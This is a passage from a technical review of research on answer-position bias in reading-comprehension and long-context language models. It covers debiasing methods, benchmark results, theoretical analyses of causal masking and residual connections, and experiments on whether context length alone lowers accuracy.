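For BERT trained on answers in later sentences, learned mixing raised F1 to between 72.30 and 80.36. It was less successful on NewsQA, where BERT trained on first-sentence answers improved from 27.99 to 44.50, still 25 points below the full-data score. This conflicts with Ko and colleagues' statement that their methods prevent performance drops in all cases. On Natural Questions, learned mixing raised the score from 56.79 to 72.83 for BERT trained on first-sentence answers. On the full SQuAD training set, where there was no gap to close, it changed the score from 88.63 to 88.44.

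### What the repair needs to know in advance

Ko and colleagues' fix needs no test examples and no questions with answers in other places. Clark and colleagues point out that giving less weight to the examples the bias model gets right requires at least a few examples where the bias fails. That method would not work here because the skewed SQuAD set has no such examples.

Correcting for position bias requires knowing that position is the problem and measuring it in the right unit. When Ko and colleagues based the prior on word positions instead of sentence positions, BERT with learned mixing scored only 38.59 F1, compared with 81.64 for the sentence prior. They attribute this to the word prior being much more spread out, which made its signal weaker.

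Tran and Kretchmar avoid the prior by removing position from the input. Their program splits the context into sentences, and a language model rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the game" with "Super Bowl 50". The question-answering model then processes each sentence separately, and the program picks the most probable answer. To make the probabilities comparable across sentences, Tran and Kretchmar also train the question-answering model on questions paired with sentences that don't contain the answer.

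Averaged over the six models, this raised F1 on later answers from 22.9 to 73.4 but lowered it on first-sentence answers from 91.1 to 81.2. Without the unanswerable questions, the two scores were only 50.8 and 65.2. BERT-base reached 68.4 on later answers, about 11 points below Ko and colleagues' result with learned mixing on nearly the same split.

This method assumes that one sentence, suitably rewritten, is enough to answer a question. One question is how much it cost to build the stadium where Super Bowl 50 was played. The stadium's name appears in one sentence of the context, and "the $1.2 billion stadium" appears in the next. If the rewriting step doesn't add the name to the second sentence, the model can't connect the cost to the stadium.

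### Distance from the question's words

Sentence number is only one way to define an answer's position. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, measure how far the answer is from the nearest word that the context shares with the question. If the answer runs from word $s$ to word $e$ and a shared word is at position $j$, the distance is

$$f(j,s,e) = \begin{cases} j - s & \text{if } j < s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \le j \le e \\ j - e & \text{if } j > e \end{cases}$$

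The relative position $d$ is the signed distance from the answer to the nearest context word that also appears in the question. For example, one SQuAD question asks in what year Notre Dame first granted doctorates, and the context includes "This changed in 1924". The word "in" also appears in the question and comes directly before the answer, "1924", so $d = -1$. Most SQuAD answers have a $d$ close to zero.

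Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT-base on four subsets of SQuAD, each limited to certain values of $d$ and containing 21,266 to 33,256 questions. The table shows some of the F1 scores.

| Values of $d$ in training | Test: −3 or less | Test: −1 | Test: 0 | Test: 1 | Test: 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.19 | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 | 81.43 |
| −1 or less | 78.17 | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 | 69.54 |
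| −1 or 1 | 65.62 | 88.70 | 69.96 | 90.88 | 66.42 |
| 0 | 60.75 | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 | 52.88 |
| 1 or more | 68.03 | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 | 75.42 |

If training included answers at the tested position, scores stay fairly close to those in the top row; otherwise, they fall by 12 to 29 points. This loss is serious, but much smaller than the loss on later sentences when models are trained on first-sentence answers.

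The top row shows that even with the full training set, BERT scores about eight to eleven points lower when the nearest shared word is three or more words away from the answer than when it is right next to it. Such examples are rarer in training, and Shinoda and colleagues connect this with the lower scores, but the examples may also be harder.

The repair uses learned mixing with a new bias model. This model is also a BERT-base, but its only input is a row of zeros and ones marking which context words also occur in the question. It can therefore learn only where answers tend to be relative to those shared words. The skew doesn't have to be worked out beforehand, but someone still has to suspect a bias in this kind of position.

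After training on examples with $d \le -1$, this repair raised F1 from 71.62 to 82.66 at $d = 1$ and from 69.54 to 75.94 at $d \ge 3$, but lowered it by about two points at $d = -1$. A handwritten bias model for the same training set, combined with the main model by a plain product, instead lowered F1 at $d = 1$ to 25.23. The paper doesn't explain this. Possibly the handwritten rule is too strong a prior, giving most words a probability of zero, so the main model never has to learn to reject them.

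Removing one bias doesn't necessarily help a model on other datasets. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) applied learned mixing, a debiasing method, to seven suspected cues in SQuAD, including which sentence contains the answer, the answer's length and its distance from words that also appear in the question. In many cases, the model relied less on the cue but also scored lower on other datasets.

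### Position and other shortcuts

Position is one of several shortcuts that can lead a model to the right answer. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three of them on SQuAD and Natural Questions:

- *Position*: the answer is in the first sentence.
- *Word matching*: the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
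- *Type matching*: the context contains only one name, date or other entity of the kind the question asks for.

They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on examples where all three shortcuts work, then tested them on examples where only one does. For both models and both datasets, F1 was highest where only the position shortcut worked, and it rose steeply there within the first few hundred training steps. This fits *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), which reports that models learn questions with shortcuts earlier than harder ones. The models learned more than the position shortcut, since scores were also higher where one of the other shortcuts worked than where none did.

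To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues used *description length*. They gave a model the training set in portions. After each portion they trained it from scratch on everything so far, and added up how many bits it needed to encode the correct answers in the next portion:

$$L = \sum_n -\log_2 p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Here $p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y_n$ for input $x_n$ before training on that example. A model that quickly learns to predict the answers needs few bits. On Natural Questions, BERT needed 6.28 kilobits for examples where only position worked, compared with 12.24 for word matching and 11.76 for type matching. On SQuAD, the figures were much closer: 4.65 for position, 4.94 for word matching and 5.75 for type matching. RoBERTa on SQuAD was an exception, needing fewer kilobits for word matching (3.73) than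 for position (4.22).

Models learn this shortcut easily, but it may also be easy to prevent by varying where answers appear in the training data. The researchers trained BERT-base on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions with different shares of first-sentence answers. When 70% of the answers were outside the first sentence, the model did equally well on first-sentence and later answers. Above 70%, its scores on first-sentence answers fell. In the full SQuAD training set, about 68% of answers come after the first sentence, and BERT trained on all of it scored nearly the same on the two groups (88.68 and 88.61), which is about what we would expect from this experiment.

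Almost no mix closed the gap for word matching or type matching. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the proportions isn't enough for these shortcuts. But questions that share many words with the sentence containing the answer may just be easier, in which case some of the gap would remain even in a model that uses no shortcut.

Balanced training also works for retrievers, which find relevant documents for a query but don't extract an answer. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) had a language model write queries about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles. They then trained eight retrievers on about 41,000 examples each, with the relevant text always in one of these places or spread evenly over all three.

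All eight models favoured the part of the document that had been relevant in training. One of them has no explicit position encoding, which is further evidence that this bias doesn't require position embeddings. Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity to position as 1 minus the ratio of a model's worst score to its best across positions. Balanced training reduced this sensitivity by 56% to 87%. It also gave BERT-base its best average score, 0.487 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.408 to 0.438 for the versions trained on skewed data.

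### Models that write their answers

BERT, BiDAF and XLNet answer by selecting positions in the context, so it isn't surprising that training can bias them toward certain positions. Ko and colleagues expected models that generate their answers as text to be less affected, but left this for future work.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, later tested FlanT5-large, a language model that writes its answers. One of their datasets, CANARD, consists of questions asked in a conversation. Consecutive questions often concern neighbouring parts of the text, so the position of the previous answer is a clue to the position of the next. Liu and colleagues divided the test questions by whether the distance between the two answers was common in the training data. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap like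 F1 but also accounts for word order.

| CANARD | Common distances | Other distances |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on CANARD | 34.0 | 17.3 |
| After training on CANARD | 67.5 | 20.8 |

Training nearly doubled the score at common distances but added only 3.5 points at the others. A model that writes out its answers can therefore still learn where answers usually are. This evidence is weaker than Ko and colleagues' because it doesn't include a comparison with a balanced training set of the same size, and because questions with unusual distances were already harder for the model before training. The effect also varies between datasets. On CoQAR, another set of conversational questions, training added 17.2 points at common distances and 12.1 at the others.

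Liu and colleagues' own fix uses the answers the model gave before the training as extra training targets, with a small weight. Nobody has to identify the bias, but the fix helps much less than learned mixing did on SQuAD. On CANARD, it lowered the score at common distances from 67.5 to 65.7 and raised it at other distances from 20.8 to 21.9.

FlanT5-large has fewer than a billion parameters, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion.

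## Does answer position still matter for current language models?

The models in the previous section learned from one skewed dataset where answers usually are. General language models learn from far more varied text, but it was unclear whether they use every part of a long context equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on leading models of the time, and its title became the usual name for the problem.

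### The 2023 test

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions whose answer is in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, they built a context of 10, 20 or 30 documents. One was the paragraph with the answer, and the others were distractors, the Wikipedia passages without the answer that a retrieval program picked as most relevant to the question.

In a controlled test, the researchers then moved the answer document from the front of the context towards the end, keeping the distractors in the same order. They counted an output as correct if it contained any of the reference answers.

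The table shows accuracy with 20 documents, or about 3,000 tokens. For comparison, the last two columns show the model's accuracy with no documents and with only the answer document.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Answer document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
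| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy formed a lopsided U when plotted against the answer's position, with a 22-point difference between the best and worst positions. When the answer was in the tenth document, the model did slightly worse than when it had no documents and had to rely on its training. Its average over the five positions was 61.1, more than two points away from its score at each position.

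Even in 2023, the depth of the U-shaped curve varied between models. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct vary by only four to five points, and LongChat-13B hardly recovers at the end.

A larger input limit didn't help. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5-Turbo in versions that accepted 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the two scored within 0.3 points of each other at every answer position in the 20-document test.

Liu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the U-shaped accuracy curve. The curve remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. They tested this because search results usually list the most relevant document first, which might lead a model to favor documents at the top. The curve also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although all the models scored higher.

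The researchers also tested the models on a task with almost no language in it, where the context was a list of paired random strings and the model had to return the partner of a given string. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but with 300 pairs the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% accuracy when the requested pair was in the worst position. When the requested string appeared before the list as well as after it, the same model got everything right. These models process text from left to right, so when the request comes only at the end, they go through the whole list before they reach the string they have to look up. For the questions about documents, however, repeating the question at the front barely changed how accuracy varied with the answer's position.

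### The same kind of test on newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeats the 20-document test with models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The test uses 500 questions per language from MLQA, a multilingual reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the difference in exact-match points between each model's best and worst answer positions.

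| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The English gaps for the four larger models are small enough that they could be mostly noise. Even if position had no effect, some answers could change between right and wrong by chance. If one in ten changed between any two positions, the expected gap between the best and worst of five positions would be about 2.3 points with 500 questions. Most of the models still had a U-shaped curve, which is harder to explain by chance. But they all answered the same questions with the same distractors, so they may share some of the noise.

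This test is also easier than the 2023 one. Its distractors are random documents from the same dataset, so the answer document is often the only one on the right subject. The U-shaped curve still appeared with random distractors in 2023, so the models have probably improved, but the drop from 22 points to 2 may overstate the improvement. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4 distractors that are relevant to the question.

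Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering had even flatter curves. The researchers looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this thinking mode than without. In 25 of them, the version without thinking failed to sort out conflicting documents, and in 18 it missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the improvement on the other 22.

In multiple-choice tests, the position of the correct option in the list can also affect accuracy, and the size of this effect can depend on the language. On general-knowledge questions without a context, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English depending on which letter was correct, but by 20.8 points in Chinese.

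### A sentence hidden in a long text

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a clear U-shaped effect of answer position in current models. They compared two general language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, with Jev, which picks from a list of options in one step without writing text.

Duan and colleagues used the simplest task in BABILong, a benchmark that hides short statements about people and places in long, unrelated prose. Each question in this task depends on one supporting sentence. The contexts were 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long. They divided each context into five equal intervals and calculated accuracy according to which interval contained the supporting sentence, combining results from all three lengths.

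All three models were least accurate when the sentence containing the answer was near the middle of the context, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. Jev only chooses between given options, so the problem must arise when the model processes the context, not when it writes an answer.

These scores come from subsets of questions rather than a controlled test, since each interval contains different questions. In BABILong, people move around, and only a person's last move counts. A supporting sentence late in the text leaves more room before it for outdated statements about the same person. That could make those questions harder, but it wouldn't produce a dip in the middle, so the U-shaped pattern is probably not just a side effect of the grouping.

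DeepSeek-V4's accuracy thus looks almost flat across answer positions in one test and U-shaped in the other. The tasks differ in at least two ways that could matter. BABILong's evidence is a single sentence among thousands of tokens of unrelated prose, while the 20-document test has a whole passage on the question's subject. BABILong's contexts also go up to 16,000 tokens. A flat curve on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same model's curve will be flat on another.

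Duan and colleagues also evaluate two GPT-6 models on their main benchmark, but their position test covers only Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3.

### Moving the evidence in fact-checking

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, varied evidence position and context length together in a controlled test. The model has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim, which is close to answering a yes-or-no question about a text.

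The researchers took 4,000 claims each from the HOVER and FEVEROUS datasets and 907 from ClimateFEVER. For each claim, they joined all the evidence sentences into one block and placed it at 11 evenly spaced points in a context of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. The filler was Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all smaller and older than DeepSeek-V4.

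The next table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS for four of the models. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four context lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence without filler | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |
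| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |

When the evidence is in the middle of the context, Llama-3.1-8B judges about half of the claims correctly. Guessing would do about as well, since half of the claims are true and half are false. The model does worse than when it is given no evidence at all, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did in 2023.

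In the larger models, the effect of answer position depends on context length. At 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B has an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.84 at most positions, with no sign of a dip. At 8,192 tokens, its accuracy is at least 0.83 with the evidence at the start and at least 0.79 with it at the end, but only 0.64 with it 70% of the way through, a drop that testing only at 2,048 tokens would have missed.

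Qwen3-32B, by contrast, is steadier across answer positions at 16,384 tokens, the longest context in the test, than at 4,096. At 16,384 tokens, its accuracy is between 0.81 and 0.83 at nine of the eleven positions. At 4,096 tokens, its lowest score (0.70) is at the very end, where a U-shaped curve would be high. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that details of the architecture or training may be responsible, but they don't test this.

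The effect of answer position can change again in much longer contexts. *HELMET* (2024) tested models of its time on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with evidence at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally did best with evidence near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, so the advantage of early evidence in the U-shaped curve had partly disappeared. The newer tests described here stop at about 16,000 tokens, and their results may not hold for contexts ten times as long.

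Position bias may affect real systems less than these tests suggest. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the bias became marginal in practical retrieval settings. Retrieval programs also return misleading passages, and if one is at the start or end, the bias towards those positions works against the correct answer. Moving the correct document to a favoured position then helps less on average.

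### Why early tokens have an advantage

Most current language models are transformers with *causal masking*, so each token can only use information from itself and earlier tokens. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of its own vector and those of earlier tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so the information in the context has to reach that token.

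*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) calculates how much each position contributes before any training. With random weights, attention is spread evenly, so each token takes the plain average of all tokens up to and including itself.

A context of three tokens is enough to show the effect. After one layer, token 3 contains one third of each token. But in a second layer, token 3 averages three vectors that are themselves averages. Token 1's vector contains only token 1, token 2's vector is half token 1, and token 3's vector is one third token 1. The share of token 1 is now

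$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61$$

Token 2 has a share of 0.28, and token 3 has 0.11. Early tokens have larger shares because more paths connect them to the output.

For a long context, write position as a fraction $x$ of its length, with 0 at the start and 1 at the end. With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two, position $x$ can reach the output through any position $z$ between $x$ and 1, and the average at $z$ gives it a weight of $1/z$. Adding up these routes gives

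$$\int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,dz = \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

Every further layer repeats the integration. For $H$ layers, the density of influence is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

For $H = 3$, this is half the square of $\ln(1/x)$:

$$\rho_3(0.1) = \frac{2.303^2}{2} \approx 2.65 \qquad \rho_3(0.9) = \frac{0.105^2}{2} \approx 0.0056$$

A token one tenth of the way into the context has about 480 times as much influence as a token nine tenths of the way in. The first tenth of the context contributes about 60% of the total influence and the last tenth about 0.02%, whereas an even spread would give each tenth 10%.

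This curve falls all the way from start to end, so causal masking alone can explain an advantage for early text but not the recovery at the end.

### What residual connections and positional encoding change

Real transformers also have *residual connections*. Each layer adds its output to its input vector, so part of a token's own information passes through unmixed. Chowdhury models this by giving the average a weight of $\alpha$ and the unchanged vector $1-\alpha$. In the three-token example with two layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which form a slight U shape.

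In Chowdhury's formula for long contexts, the last token keeps a share of $(1-\alpha)^H$, the part of its information that skips the mixing in every layer. This is a spike at the very end of the curve. Paths that go through the mixing $r$ times spread their influence according to $\rho_r(x)$, the density for $r$ layers given above, so the rest of the curve is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r\,(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\rho_r(x)$$

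With three layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the last token keeps 12.5% of the influence. The density of the remaining influence falls from 1.57 at $x = 0.1$ to 0.66 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.42 at $x = 0.9$.

The formula's curve falls towards the end and spikes only at the last token. In the 2023 test, the question came after the documents, so the last token was never part of a document. The formula therefore doesn't explain why accuracy should be higher when the answer is in the twentieth document than when it is in the tenth. Chowdhury reports that after training, the last token's advantage spreads over the last 10% to 15% of the context. This learned change is a more likely explanation for the rise at the right end of the accuracy curve.

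The spike also depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 24 layers, the last token keeps about 8% of the influence if $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 0.000006% if $\alpha = 0.5$. An even split over 2,048 tokens would give each token about 0.05%.

*Positional encoding*, a transformer's method of representing word order, can also favour recent text. ALiBi, for example, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a mild condition on the attention patterns, any encoding that favours recent tokens in this way shifts influence towards the end of the input. They prove under the same condition that stronger residual connections also do this, and that causal masking shifts influence towards the start as layers accumulate.

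Another common method, RoPE, rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Chowdhury shows that this makes no difference before training, because a random vector is just as random after a rotation. In an untrained 24-layer network, the influence curves with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99. A trained network can use the rotations to prefer nearby tokens, so this result is compatible with that of Herasimchyk and colleagues.

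### Do these mechanisms always produce a U?

Chowdhury also measured influence in the same small network, Qwen2-0.5B, after full training. Influence here means how much the last token's final vector changes when the input at a given position changes slightly. On 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens, training deepened the valley, raising the ratio of highest to lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that the effect is "a structural inevitability" of such models, but also states in the same paper that training might overcome it.

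Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, are more cautious. They study a general transformer whose attention can take any pattern and change during training. In their analysis, causal masking can strengthen early positions, and residual connections can preserve an advantage that late positions already have, but "neither mechanism alone forces a U-shaped profile". Their proof that the middle is weaker than both ends requires additional conditions, for example on how strongly the different paths of influence are correlated, though a U-shaped profile can also arise without them.

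The two results are mathematically compatible. Chowdhury's formula covers the special case of uniform attention and random weights, and a trained network no longer meets those conditions. Only the word "inevitability" is too strong. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped profile either. They also prove that with a constant mixing weight, all influence shifts to the first token as the number of layers grows without limit, so the U shape disappears.

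Their theory fits trained models well. They estimated each layer's mixing weight from the model's internal vectors and predicted each position's influence. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. But the estimates come from trained networks, so, as Chowdhury objects, we can't tell from a good fit how much is due to the architecture and how much to what the network learned.

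None of these measurements is an accuracy score. If a model needs only a little influence from the middle of the context to answer correctly, its accuracy can be flat across answer positions even when its influence curve is a deep U shape. This would reconcile the theories with Qwen3-32B's flat results at 16,384 tokens.

### Architecture or training data?

Ko and colleagues showed that training data alone can cause a strong position bias, even in BERT, which has no causal mask. For current language models, the evidence on the roles of training data and the causal mask is mixed.

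Untrained networks provide the best evidence that architecture causes position bias, because training data can't have caused any bias they show. But they can't answer questions, so they can only show that some input positions influence the output more than others.

Liu and colleagues' results with Llama-2 count against a purely architectural explanation. The model with 7 billion parameters favoured only the end of the context, while those with 13 and 70 billion favoured both the beginning and the end. All three are causal transformers with residual connections. They differ in their number of layers, but in the theories more layers should strengthen an early advantage that is already visible with two or three, so the smallest model should have shown it too.

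Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, part of which processes the context without a causal mask. On contexts within the 2,048 tokens it was trained on, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the answer's position. On longer contexts, it too did worse when the answer was in the middle. The missing mask may explain why position mattered little on the shorter contexts, but it can't explain why position mattered more beyond the training length. This difference suggests that the context lengths used in training affect how well the model handles answer position.

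Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, is probably not the main cause of the U-shaped pattern, in which accuracy is highest when the answer is near the start or end of the context. MPT-30B showed this pattern both before and after instruction training, though the gap between its best and worst positions shrank from almost 10 points to about 4. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, further training reduced the gap from 20 points to 10.

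Other researchers changed the training data. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss in the middle to training that never teaches a model that any position can hold important information. It reports largely overcoming this loss by giving Mistral-7B extra training on questions whose answers depended on short segments within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) proposes another training method to flatten the U-shaped curve. Success with such methods shows that the architecture doesn't make the curve unavoidable, but the original curve may still have come from the architecture rather than poor data, because training may be able to compensate for an architectural bias.

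To separate the effects of training data and architecture, researchers would need to train networks from scratch and vary the two independently. One group of networks would share an architecture, but the useful information in their training texts would be mostly early, mostly late or evenly spread. If the data are the main cause, accuracy should be highest where the useful information was concentrated in training, as it was in Yu and colleagues' retrievers, and roughly equal across positions when that information was evenly spread. If the architecture is the main cause, all of these networks should still show the U-shaped pattern.

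Another group of models would train on identical, evenly spread data with different masks, residual strengths and positional encodings. If the cause is architectural, the curve should change with these settings in the directions that Herasimchyk and colleagues derive. Both groups would need accuracy tests as well as influence measurements. They would also need enough training to answer questions at all, since Chowdhury's only training run from scratch lasted 100 steps.

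## Does a longer context lower accuracy by itself?

The position tests compared contexts of equal length. Comparing different lengths is harder, because a long context usually differs from a short one in other ways too. Lyu's BERT models, for example, did worse on full NewsQA articles than on single sentences, but a full article is not only longer. It also contains other names and dates that a model could mistake for the answer. (Lyu and colleagues' result on context length doesn't settle the matter, since it concerned training contexts.)

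When a model does worse on long contexts, there are at least four possible causes, and each requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests for it |
|---|---|
| The model can't find the evidence | Ask it to copy the evidence out of the long context |
| Distractor text misleads it | Keep the length the same and replace related text with meaningless filler |
| The question needs several pieces of evidence | In the same contexts, compare questions that need one passage with questions that need several |
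| Length itself does harm | Add filler with nothing misleading in it, and check that the model can still find the evidence |

Distractor text affects accuracy. The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 all scored higher when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages than when they were relevant to the question. It is harder to show that length itself has an effect, because researchers first have to rule out the other three causes.

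### Evidence first, question last

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by making the evidence as easy to find as possible. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the context and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays by Paul Graham. The start is one of the two positions where accuracy is highest in the U-shaped curve.

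The problems came from four sources:

- *GSM8K* has maths word problems. The evidence here includes worked steps towards the answer.
- *MMLU* has multiple-choice exam questions. The evidence is the description of the problem, and the four options come after the filler.
- *HumanEval* has short programming tasks.
- *VarSum*, which the researchers made themselves, lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.

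None of these is reading comprehension in the narrow sense, because the model has to work something out instead of just finding the answer in the text.

Du and colleagues checked whether the models could still find the evidence by asking them, in a separate run, to recite it and the question word for word. A single wrong character counted as a failure. The table shows the results for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays.

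| Model | Task | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens | Exact recitation, no filler | Exact recitation, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | VarSum | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama | MMLU | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 57.3 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| Mistral | VarSum | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 70.6 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 84.6 |
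| Mistral | MMLU | 54.1 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | HumanEval | 34.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as without filler, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points. Even if it got the other 30 wrong because it couldn't find the evidence, that would explain only 3 of the 24 points. Random guessing would score about 25% on four options, so the model lost well over half of its advantage over guessing. Mistral's result on VarSum was even more extreme, as it recited the list of variables and the question in 99% of cases but added the three numbers correctly in only 2%.

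Mistral's recitation on MMLU dropped by almost 29 points at 30,000 tokens, close to its advertised limit of 32,000, so it may have lost some accuracy there because it could no longer find the evidence. But its accuracy had already fallen by 13.9 points at 7,500 tokens, where it still recited as well as it did without filler.

The recitation results show that the evidence was still accessible, but not that the model used it while answering. In the recitation run, the model copies the text one token at a time. In the MMLU answering run, the prompt ends with "The correct option is" and the model must reply with only a number, so it has to use the distant evidence immediately.

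In one of the paper's examples, the model fails even after restating the problem correctly. The context gives x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, and the question asks for x3 if x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces in between, the model writes that x2 equals 100 and that it has to add 46. It then writes that it does not know the value of x2 and gives no answer.

### Blank and hidden filler

The essays could still distract a model even though they are unrelated to the problems, so Du and colleagues repeated the test in three versions with less distracting filler. In one, they replaced the essays with spaces. In another, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, which left only the gap in position between the evidence and the question. In the third, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence came directly before the question.

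The next table shows how many points accuracy fell in each version with 30,000 filler tokens. It leaves out HumanEval because the paper's text and tables differ on Llama's loss with spaces.

| Model | Task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | VarSum | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
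| Llama | MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral | VarSum | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |

Replacing the essays with spaces reduced the loss in every row, so even unrelated prose distracts the models. The size of this effect depends on the task. For Llama, the essays account for 37 of the 85 points lost on VarSum but only 4 of the 24 points lost on MMLU. The remaining points were lost even when the filler was only spaces.

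Small differences in the table are unreliable, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. Mistral's score on GSM8K without filler ranged from 64.2 to 70.6 across the experiments. Llama's loss on VarSum with masked filler was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000. Still, every number in the table is a loss, and most are too large for this kind of noise to explain.

Blank tokens can do harm because of the way attention works. A token's attention weights come from a softmax, so they always add up to 1, and every additional token competes for a share. Suppose that 100 evidence tokens each have the attention score $a$ and $n$ blank tokens each have the score $b$. The evidence then gets this share of the attention:

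$$\frac{100\,e^{a}}{100\,e^{a} + n\,e^{b}}$$

For the evidence to get 90% of the attention, its score $a$ has to be 4.5 higher than the blank tokens' score $b$ when there are 1,000 blank tokens, and 7.9 higher when there are 30,000. So a model that separates evidence from blanks well enough for short contexts may not do so for long ones.

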